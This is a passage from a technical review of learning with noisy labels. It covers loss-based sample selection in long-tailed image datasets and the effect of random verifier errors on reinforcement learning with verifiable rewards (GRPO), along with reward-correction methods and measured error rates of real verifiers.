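Large neural networks eventually memorise wrong labels, but they usually fit the correct ones first, because these follow patterns that many examples share. Many methods for noisy labels rely on this order. After some initial training, they keep the low-loss examples as probably correct and drop or relabel the rest. Co-teaching, for instance, trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. DivideMix splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups and treats the high-loss ones as unlabelled.

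However, a network also learns common classes before rare ones. Suppose that partway through training, a network assigns a 30% probability of illness to ill people and 5% to healthy people. The table shows the log loss for each kind of record.

| True class | Recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | Positive (correct) | 1.20 |
| Ill | Negative (wrong) | 0.36 |
| Healthy | Negative (correct) | 0.05 |
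| Healthy | Positive (wrong) | 3.00 |

A rule that keeps every record with a loss below 1 removes the false positives, as intended. It also removes all the ill people with correct labels and keeps those mislabelled as healthy. The network then trains on data with no positive labels, so its predicted probability of illness for ill people falls further, and the loss on those with correct labels rises.

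Discarding the right number of records doesn't solve this. In the screening records, 2,080 labels are wrong. If the network cannot yet distinguish ill people from healthy ones and gives everyone a low probability of illness, all 2,880 recorded positives have a higher loss than any recorded negative. Dropping the 2,080 records with the highest loss would remove about 650 of the 900 correct positives and none of the 100 missed cases.

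Most research on this problem uses datasets with many classes. A dataset is long-tailed if a few "head" classes contain most of the examples and many "tail" classes have only a few each. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. With two classes, a prevalence of 1% corresponds to a factor of 99. Researchers usually make long-tailed versions of the balanced image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by deleting images so that class size shrinks by a constant proportion from each class to the next. At an imbalance factor of 50, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in its largest class and 100 in its smallest.

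*Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports losses on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 20 and 40% noise. Some correctly labelled images from tail classes had higher losses than mislabelled images from head classes, so no single loss cutoff could separate correct labels from wrong ones.

### Selecting a quota from each class

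Liu and colleagues replace the single cutoff with a quota for each class. They train the network on all the data for 40 rounds, then sort the images by loss within each recorded class. The quota is the average class size multiplied by the estimated share of correct labels. The method keeps that many of the lowest-loss images from each class, or all of them if the class has fewer images than the quota.

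With an imbalance factor of 50 and 20% noise, CIFAR-10 has about 14,000 images and the quota is 1,120 per class. The quota removes images only from the four largest classes. This stops head classes from crowding out tail classes, but the method keeps every image in the other six classes, including the mislabelled ones.

Later steps try to limit the harm from these errors. The method blends pairs of selected images, and their labels, giving more weight to the image on which the network is more confident. For the images it did not select, it builds new labels from a running average of the network's past predictions. It uses a new label only if the predicted class has had a clear enough lead over the others during training.

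Liu and colleagues created noise by randomly reassigning a fixed share of the labels in each class to the other classes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten rounds of training. All classes in the test set are the same size, so accuracy equals the average recall across classes.

| Method | Balanced, 20% noise | Balanced, 60% noise | Factor 50, 20% noise | Factor 50, 60% noise |
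|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 45.3% | 52.2% | 24.0% |
| Co-teaching | 88.8% | 75.4% | 55.5% | 21.3% |
| DivideMix | 91.6% | 79.3% | 62.8% | 30.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 94.3% | 91.8% | 75.4% | 54.1% |

At 60% noise, Co-teaching scored 30 points higher than ordinary training on the balanced data but almost 3 points lower on the long-tailed data. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 50 and 60% noise, the new method reached 27.3%, compared with 18.6% for the best competing method and 9.4% for ordinary training.

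The quotas account for only part of this gain. With an imbalance factor of 50 and 20% noise on CIFAR-10, adding them to ordinary training raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.7%, and the other steps raised it to 75.4%. The quotas raised accuracy by about as much on balanced data. Liu and colleagues did not combine the later steps with ordinary low-loss selection, so the advantage of quotas over a single cutoff is unclear. They also ran the competing methods with default settings, which their developers had mostly chosen for balanced data.

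The gains were smaller on images with naturally noisy labels. The new method's accuracy averaged 85.3% over three sets of web images of aircraft, birds and cars, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor. On Clothing1M, the new method and the best competitor both reached 75.0%.

### Measuring distance instead of loss

*Robust long-tailed learning under label noise* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents RoLT, a method that finds wrong labels using the network's internal representation of each image instead of the loss. This representation is a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar images. The loss depends on the network's final decision, which favours head classes, but the representation may still place a tail image near others of its class when that decision is wrong.

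For each recorded class, RoLT averages the representations of all its images to get a prototype. It then splits the class into a near group and a far group by fitting two normal distributions to the images' distances from this prototype. RoLT treats the near group as correctly labelled, recalculates the prototype from that group alone, and splits the class again. Because each class is split separately, a cutoff that suits a tightly clustered class doesn't exclude all the images in a more scattered one.

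Images in the far group stay in the training data with a softer label, which splits its weight equally between the network's prediction, the class with the nearest prototype, the original label, and a uniform distribution over all classes. An image from a rare class that is wrongly flagged as mislabelled therefore still counts partly towards its own class.

Wei, Shi and colleagues found that distance helps separate right labels from wrong ones in rare classes, but less well than in common ones. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100 and 20% noise, the AUC was 0.95 for classes with more than 100 images and 0.83 for classes with fewer than 20. At 50% noise, it was 0.92 and 0.74.

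The paper's most useful experiment compares DivideMix with RoLT+, which is the same method except that it selects by distance instead of loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at the end of training under asymmetric noise.

| Imbalance factor | DivideMix, 20% noise | RoLT+, 20% noise | DivideMix, 40% noise | RoLT+, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.8% | 79.8% | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| 50 | 56.9% | 67.1% | 46.5% | 60.1% |
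| 100 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 32.7% | 54.1% |

The two methods are almost equal at an imbalance factor of 10, and were about equal in a separate test on balanced data. At a factor of 100 and 40% noise, RoLT+ is 21 points ahead, which is good evidence that loss-based selection is a large part of the problem. The gap is only about 6 points when comparing the best accuracy each method reached at any time during training, so much of the damage happens late in training.

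The simpler RoLT, which trains one network, also did well against methods designed for imbalance. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100 and 50% label noise, its final accuracy was 55%, compared with 27% for ordinary training and 41% for LDAM-DRW, which gives rare classes wider margins and, late in training, larger weights.

A model's average accuracy can improve while it still recognises almost no examples from the rarest classes. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100 and 50% label noise, the soft labels raised overall accuracy from 14.2% to 19.6%, but accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images rose only from 0.04% to 1.7%. Giving rare classes more weight late in training raised it to 6.2%.

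RoLT also has a weakness on clean data, where it may discard correct labels because it always looks for two groups in each class. On 50 classes from WebVision, a collection of web images with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, RoLT+ reached 77.6%, barely above DivideMix's 77.3%. Other methods combine several signals. TABASCO, according to *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (2024), uses two complementary measures to separate clean examples from noisy ones, especially in tail classes.

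### Why equal noise rates can mean different noise

A noise rate of 20% doesn't fully describe the noise in a long-tailed dataset, because it doesn't specify which classes the wrong labels go to. They can go to all other classes equally, which keeps the flip rate into each class constant, or in proportion to class size. The table compares these two schemes for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 50, when 20% of the examples in each class are mislabelled.

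| Where wrong labels go | Largest class: share of recorded labels that are wrong | Smallest class: recorded size | Smallest class: share of recorded labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to all other classes | 5% | 389 | 79% |
| In proportion to class size | 16% | 106 | 25% |

The smallest class truly has 100 images, and 80 of them keep their label under either scheme. Splitting each class's mislabelled images equally among the other classes adds 309 wrongly labelled images to these 80, while splitting them in proportion to class size adds only 26. The equal split also makes the recorded data look less imbalanced than they are.

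The difference affects the methods as well as the scores. With equal shares, the smallest recorded class contains 111 images from the largest class and only 80 of its own. A prototype calculated from that class could be closer to the largest class's images, and the distance-based method would then keep the mislabelled images and treat the correct labels as likely errors. Under the proportional scheme, the class's own images are a clear majority.

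Liu and colleagues spread wrong labels equally. Wei, Shi and colleagues use a matrix of flip rates between classes for their main experiments, and for asymmetric noise they follow earlier papers on balanced data. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 50 and 20% noise, Liu and colleagues report 75.4% accuracy, and Wei, Shi and colleagues report 77.7% for RoLT. These figures don't show which method is better because the methods weren't tested on the same noisy labels.

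### When deliberate relabelling helps

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, improved classifiers by deliberately adding wrong labels. Their method relabels some majority examples as minority ones, never the reverse. It first trains a classifier on the original data and uses it to estimate the probability that each majority example belongs to the minority class. Examples with unusually high probabilities are likely to be relabelled, and those below a cutoff never are. Cross-validation can set the cutoff. The method then trains a new classifier on the changed labels.

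The flips move the decision boundary because they raise the noisy class probability of borderline cases. If ρ is the chance that a truly negative case gets flipped, then

noisy η = η + (1 − η)ρ

A threshold of one half on the noisy class probability η corresponds to true odds of 1 − 2ρ to 1, where ρ is the flip rate at the boundary. With no flips, the odds are 1 to 1. When ρ is 28%, the odds are 0.44 to 1, which is a true class probability of 31%.

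Hu and colleagues show that the probability threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is below one half whenever the classes overlap. In the blood value example with 10% prevalence, the most accurate cutoff is 1.10, which gives an F1 of 0.57. The maximum F1 is 0.61, at a cutoff of 0.69, where the probability of illness is 31%. Mislabelling 28% of the healthy people at that value as ill would move the boundary there. Recall would rise from 46% to 62%, and the overall error rate from 7.0% to 7.9%.

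Hu and colleagues tested the method on 32 two-class datasets with imbalance factors from about 2 to 50. On average, it ranked above six resampling methods on F1 and the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls. It was not the best on AUC. This fits the explanation, because moving a boundary does not change the ranking of cases.

They also added it to existing methods for imbalanced images. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100, adding it to MiSLAS raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 35.3% and lowered it on the most common ones from 62.1% to 56.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.5% on a test set that gives every class equal weight. The network's predicted probabilities became less reliable, with their average gap from the observed frequencies growing from 5.4 to 9.6 percentage points.

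These gains came from only 65 flips on CIFAR-100 and 44 on CIFAR-10. But the smallest CIFAR-10 class had just 50 images, so 44 well-chosen additions change the tail considerably.

In the blood value example, a clinic could get the same improvement by lowering its threshold from 50% to 31%, without changing any labels. The tests on two-class data compared relabelling with resampling, so they do not show that relabelling beats a better threshold. Relabelling may help neural networks more, because changing the labels also changes what the network learns.

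Accidental noise rarely has this form. A constant false positive rate could in principle move the boundary to the same place, but a would have to be 28% for all healthy people, which would make a quarter of all labels wrong, compared with only about 5% for flips in proportion to η. Where b is larger than a, as in most diagnosis codes, the noise moves the boundary the other way, so the classifier finds even fewer of the rare cases.

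## How do a verifier's random errors act as the pass rate changes?

In the experiments so far, the training cases existed before training began. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model produces its own. For each prompt, such as a maths problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A verifier then gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. The verifier may be a program that compares the final result with an answer key, a set of tests that run the model's code, or another language model. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, depending on their rewards. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group:

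advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### Verdicts as noisy labels

The verifier's verdicts serve as the recorded labels, and the pass rate s, the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are truly correct, serves as the prevalence. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability b (the false-negative rate). If it errs at random, its errors are class-conditional noise, and the contamination formulas apply unchanged. The table shows the results for a = b = 10%.

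| Pass rate (s) | Share of answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% | 31% |
| 95% | 86% | 99.4% | 68% |

A supervised dataset has one prevalence, which stays fixed throughout training. In RLVR every prompt has its own pass rate, so a single run can contain prompts from every row of the table, and successful training moves them down the table as their pass rates rise. Early on, most of the rewards for a hard prompt go to wrong answers. If the model learns to solve the prompt anyway, wrong answers stop receiving most of the rewards, and eventually most of the rejected answers are right.

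The other difference is that the learner produces the cases. Rewarding a wrong answer makes the model more likely to write that answer again, whereas mislabeling a healthy person does not create more healthy people. Random errors limit this feedback because the verifier rewards all wrong answers at the same rate and, as long as J is positive, rewards right answers more often.

### The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers

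*Rate or Fate?*, which introduced the analysis of J for this kind of training, derives how strongly GRPO favours right answers when the verdicts are noisy. In a large group, the mean reward is the share of answers accepted, which follows the formula for the recorded prevalence:

q = a + Js

Since each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ = √[q(1 − q)]. A right answer gets a reward with probability 1 − b, so its expected advantage is (1 − b − q)/σ. A wrong answer gets one with probability a, so its expected advantage is (a − q)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first gives *Rate or Fate?*'s result:

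gap = (1 − a − b)/σ = J/σ

Because σ is positive, the sign of J sets the direction of learning. If J is positive, training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If J is zero, the pass rate drifts at random, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse.

The paper then treats each prompt as a choice between a right and a wrong answer. The pass rate changes at the speed

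η × (J/σ) × s²(1 − s)²

where η is the learning rate. A prompt with a pass rate of zero stays at zero, because there are no right answers to reward. Every other prompt eventually approaches a pass rate of 100% if J is positive, however noisy the verdicts are. The paper sums this up as "rate, not fate".

Its equation for the loss of speed contains a misprint. The equation makes the ratio of noisy speed to clean speed proportional to 1/J, but according to the text below it, training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5, so the ratio should be proportional to J. Noise also changes σ, so the full ratio is J times the clean σ divided by the noisy σ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) also derives this factor. With a = b = 25%, speed falls to half its clean value at a pass rate of 50%, but to about a quarter at a pass rate of 5%.

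A model can therefore learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J. The table gives the gap for a perfect verifier and for two verifiers with J = 0.9.

| Pass rate (s) | No errors | a = 10%, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

At a pass rate of 5%, false positives raise the share of accepted answers to 14.5%. This increases σ, and dividing by a larger σ shrinks every advantage. False negatives lower the share to 4.5%, which reduces σ and offsets about half of the loss in J. At a pass rate of 95%, false negatives increase σ and false positives reduce it.

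These differences come from the division by σ. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division, and its gap is J at every pass rate, so the false positive and false negative rates reduce it equally.

Under the speed formula, a prompt that starts at a 5% pass rate takes 38% longer to reach 50% with a false positive rate (a) of 10% than with no errors, but only 7% longer with a false negative rate (b) of 10%. From 50% to 95%, false positives add 7% and false negatives add 38%. Going from 5% to 95% takes 22% longer in both cases. False positives therefore do more harm in a short run on hard prompts, and false negatives do more harm when the model can already solve most prompts.

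The formula exaggerates this contrast for small groups. In a group of eight, an answer's advantage can't exceed √7, or about 2.6, which it reaches when it is the only answer accepted. Averaged over all possible groups of eight at a pass rate of 5%, the gap is 2.5 for a perfect verifier, 2.0 with a = 10% and 2.2 with b = 10%. False positives still shrink the gap more than false negatives do, but the difference is much smaller than the formula's 2.6 against 4.3.

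### Experiments with random flips

*Rate or Fate?* tested its predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. Unit tests marked the answers, and the experimenters flipped individual verdicts at random. Each run went through about 10,000 problems twice, with eight answers per group. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs.

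| J | a | b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose with J, as the theory predicts. The difference between the two verifiers with J = 0.3 also fits the theory. At a pass rate of 13%, the gap is 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when all are false positives.

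The paper's other explanation for that difference does not work. It shows that late in training, the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if b is zero and like 1/t otherwise, where t is training time. The rates differ because false negatives keep σ from vanishing when almost every answer is right. This favours the verifier without false negatives, but that verifier did worse in the experiment.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the formula predicts. The initial gap should have been about −0.2, compared with 3.0 for clean rewards, yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time clean training took to gain 8. The paper suggests that long answers may have contributed. A worsening model may exceed the length limit more often, and the training software gives overlong answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

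None of the noisy runs caught up with clean training. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about speed, but two passes through the data are too few to test whether noisy training would eventually reach the same accuracy.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others, mainly by the share of unit tests that its programs passed. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results of a whole group at once with probability p. Late in training, the score was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at p = 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. Because of random variation between runs, the true loss at 20% could be almost 0.03.

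Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so on average the advantages are multiplied by 1 − 2p. Flipping answers one at a time also changes σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If p is 10%, both kinds of noise leave 80% of the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers at a pass rate of one half. At a pass rate of 5% or 95%, whole-group flips still leave 80%, but single flips leave only about 50% in large groups. Experiments by Plesner and colleagues are consistent with this. At p = 10%, the best score during training was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single flips, although they ran the single flips only twice.

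Some of the improvement in these runs may have had little to do with programming. An answer without a proper code block got a penalty of 0.25, which the noise never changed. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so even at p = 50% it could raise its score by learning to produce a code block.

Plesner and colleagues also tried all 25 combinations of five values of a and b, from 5% to 50%, using the same random seed throughout. With a = 5% and b = 50%, the best score was 0.896, and with the rates exchanged it was 0.878. They explain that their design cannot show that false positives are worse. For each group, they made two random decisions: whether to fail every test result that should have passed, and whether to pass every one that should have failed. If only one of these happens, all the answers get the same reward and the advantages are all zero. If both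 happen, the advantages reverse. The probabilities of these outcomes stay the same when a and b are exchanged, so the difference in scores must come from chance or from a negligible effect of the code-block penalty.

Exchanging a verifier's false positive rate (a) and false negative rate (b) changes its accuracy unless the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 80%, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones gives the right verdict on 59% of answers. With the rates exchanged, it is right on 86%, although J = 1 − a − b is 0.45 in both cases. Comparing verifiers at equal accuracy is therefore a different experiment from comparing them at equal J.

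Two further studies disagree about how much total noise a model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. When 50% of the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero, it did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

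El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts on single answers to maths problems and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B at a = 40% and b = 50%, where J is only 0.1.

### Why the verdicts differ

The value of J does little to explain the differences between these studies.

| Study | Model | What was flipped | a | b | J | Clean result | Noisy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
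| *Rate or Fate?* | Qwen2.5-3B | Single answers | 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Whole questions | 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Whole groups | 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Single answers | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Single answers | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |

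The training budget is one reason the losses differ between studies. If noise only slows learning, it will lower final accuracy in a short run but may have little visible effect by the end of a long one. The unit of noise also matters, since the two studies with the smallest losses relative to their J flipped the verifier's verdicts for whole questions or whole groups.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model it started from. The pass rate then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the rewards but not the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the pass rate then settles strictly lower than it would without noise, a loss that more training cannot remove.

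Their formula gives the size of the loss, which their theorem does not. Suppose the starting pass rate is 20% and a = b = 10%. With a penalty weight of 1, the pass rate settles at about 55%, compared with 68% without errors. With a weight of 0.1, both figures are above 99.9%. In this idealised model, errors therefore barely lower the final pass rate when the penalty is light. They may matter more in practice, because training stops long before the pass rate settles.

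GRPO normally clips its updates, which limits how much one step can change the probability of each word or word fragment. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy training by about 6 points, so its omission may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

None of this explains the difference between the last two rows of the table, which come from the same study and have the same flip rates. Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. A small loss can mean that a model tolerates noise, but it can also mean that the model gained little from clean training and so had little to lose.

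### Correcting the rewards

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the backward and forward corrections from supervised learning to RLVR. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − a) / J

When a verifier accepts a = 10% of wrong answers and rejects b = 20% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

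This correction doesn't change the advantages when used directly in GRPO. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant. Subtracting the group mean cancels the first change, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the second. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale.

Their forward correction needs only b. It skips the usual advantage and gives each accepted answer a weight of b and each rejected answer a weight of b − 1. For right answers, the average weight is

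(1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0

and for wrong answers it is

ab + (1 − a)(b − 1) = −J

So, on average, the model shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones. As in supervised learning, the backward correction is erratic when J is small because it divides by J, and the forward correction avoids this division.

Both methods change less than their names suggest. The forward weight is the original reward minus the constant 1 − b, and subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change the average direction of the update. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward correction worked about equally well when they supplied a value of b up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. They acknowledge that the average direction is unchanged, but argue that the constant still matters in small batches and when clipping and the KL penalty are applied.

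The backward correction likewise only rescales the updates. If a and b are constant, random errors change the speed of learning for a prompt but not its average direction. However, both corrections change how much weight each prompt gets, because they drop the division by the group's standard deviation. Comparing them with ordinary GRPO therefore tests the correction and the new normalisation together.

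To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the second verifier overturns 10 of 70 sampled rejections. At that rate, about 100 of the 700 rejected answers are correct, so b is about 100/(300 + 100), or 25%.

This estimate assumes that the first verifier accepts no wrong answers and that the second makes no mistakes. On hard prompts, even a few mistakes by the second verifier can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the pass rate is 5% and the true b is 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, the first verifier accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and rejects the other 5, along with all 950 wrong ones. A second verifier that approves 5% of wrong answers would overturn about 52 of these rejections if it checked them all, and the estimate of b would be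 54%.

The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. The "appeals" column shows accuracy when the second verifier could overturn rejections but there was no forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
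| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When the models had eight attempts at each problem, it raised the scores of two models and slightly lowered those of the other two.

Cai and colleagues saw much larger effects with artificial noise that depended on the answer's format. They set a to 20% and b to 5% or 45%. Without correction, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy to 17.6%, while with either correction it reached 31% to 32%. The J/σ formula does not predict this drop, because J was positive for both formats. The errors were not fully random, since b depended on the format and the same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict.

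Uncorrected noise can also damage abilities that the training did not target. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after the model was trained on noisy maths rewards. With either correction, it stayed at about 74%.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction in Dr. GRPO, where it divides every advantage by J. This strengthens the rewards relative to the KL penalty but adds no information. Even so, with a = 10% and b = 20%, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with the correction and 59.8% without it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 65.7% with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction may act as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the clean run did not have the best balance between the rewards and the KL penalty.

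For ordinary GRPO, they also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation. In one test, a learned reward model served as the verifier for Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the backward correction alone and 79.1% with both steps. They take the drop as confirmation that the correction needs both steps. But their own analysis shows that the backward correction alone leaves the advantages unchanged, so it should not have changed accuracy. The 3.7-point drop must come from chance or from details of the software, and it is larger than the full method's gain over no correction.

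### Sampling again until the verifier accepts

A verifier can also help after training. The user has the model answer the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the first answer that the verifier accepts. The probability that this answer is correct is 1 − c₊, which depends on a, b and s but not on the number of attempts. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer.

The table shows how often the user ends up with a right answer to a prompt with a 5% pass rate, if the user gives up when the verifier accepts nothing.

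| Verifier | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| a = 0, b = 10% | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| a = 10%, b = 10% | 25% | 32% | 32% |

False negatives only make the search longer, but false positives cap the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. The cap is lowest on hard prompts, where repeated sampling would otherwise help most. At a pass rate of 1%, the same verifier with a = b = 10% caps accuracy at 8%.

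Repeated sampling from a weak model therefore cannot always replace a stronger model. A single unverified answer from a model with a 40% pass rate would beat the weak model's result in the last row.

If a verifier's errors are independent from one run to the next, checking each accepted answer again and keeping only those that pass makes the remaining answers more likely to be right. When the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, each approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9. At a pass rate of 5%, an answer has a 32% chance of being right after one approval and an 81% chance after two. Rechecking doesn't help if the verifier is a program that always returns the same verdict on the same answer.

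If a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, the user can also choose to accept only very high scores. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 80% of right answers but accepts only 0.1% of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 5%, the ceiling rises to 91%, but the user needs about 91 attempts on average instead of 7. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work showing that the accuracy achievable this way depends on the verifier's behavior when its false-positive rate is near zero, and that tests with few attempts cannot predict that accuracy.

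## Do real verifiers err at random, and in which direction?

Real verifiers seldom err at random. A verifier usually makes the same mistake each time it checks the same answer, and most types err mainly in one direction. Checkers that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, small sets of unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and language model judges are often too lenient.

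### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi list rates that others have measured. The first two rows of the table come from Cai and colleagues, and the third comes from El Mansouri and colleagues, whose test set included artificially corrupted answers.

| Verifier | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
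| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

At a pass rate of 20%, 62% of the answers this judge accepts would be wrong. The reward model doesn't err in the usual direction. It outputs scores, so its error rates also depend on the cutoff for acceptance.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on maths answers, with GPT-4o's judgement as the reference. More than 99% of the accepted answers were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, 22% on a difficult problem set, and over 40% on general science questions. The 99% is a share of accepted answers, whereas a is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, so a can exceed 1%. For example, if 80% of answers are right and the checker rejects 14% of those, a is about 3.5% at a precision of 99%.

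Unit tests run a program on a few inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can pass. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

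*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers. The results were similar when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but differed a lot when the answers were complex mathematical objects.

### A share of rejections is not a flip rate

An often-quoted figure for false negatives comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A reasoning model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 maths problems, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models re-checked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

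The 38.5% is a contamination, c₋, because it is a share of the rejected answers. The paper's abstract presents it as a share of all answers, and Cai and colleagues cite it as a false-negative rate. The false-negative rate, b, is the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers divided by all the right answers, including those the checker accepted. If the checker accepted the other 774,000 or so answers and these were right, b was only about 10%.

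The table shows how much the pass rate matters. For a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, it gives the value of b at which 38.5% of the rejected answers would be correct.

| Pass rate (s) | b |
|---|---|
| 40% | 94% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 86% | 10% |
| 95% | 3% |

The model in the audit probably got about 86% of the answers right. For a weaker model with a pass rate of 20%, the same b of 10% would mean only 2.4% of rejected answers were right. Xu and colleagues also report that c₋ exceeded 50% for one source of school problems. The checker may have handled those answers badly, or the problems may have been easy.

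The figure for their training runs has a different denominator, all answers written during training. About 20% of these were right but rejected, so if half of them were right, b was 40%. This is much higher than in the audit, probably because of how they chose the problems. To get hard ones, they took those on which only one in four of a strong model's answers had passed, which also selects problems on which the checker often rejects right answers.

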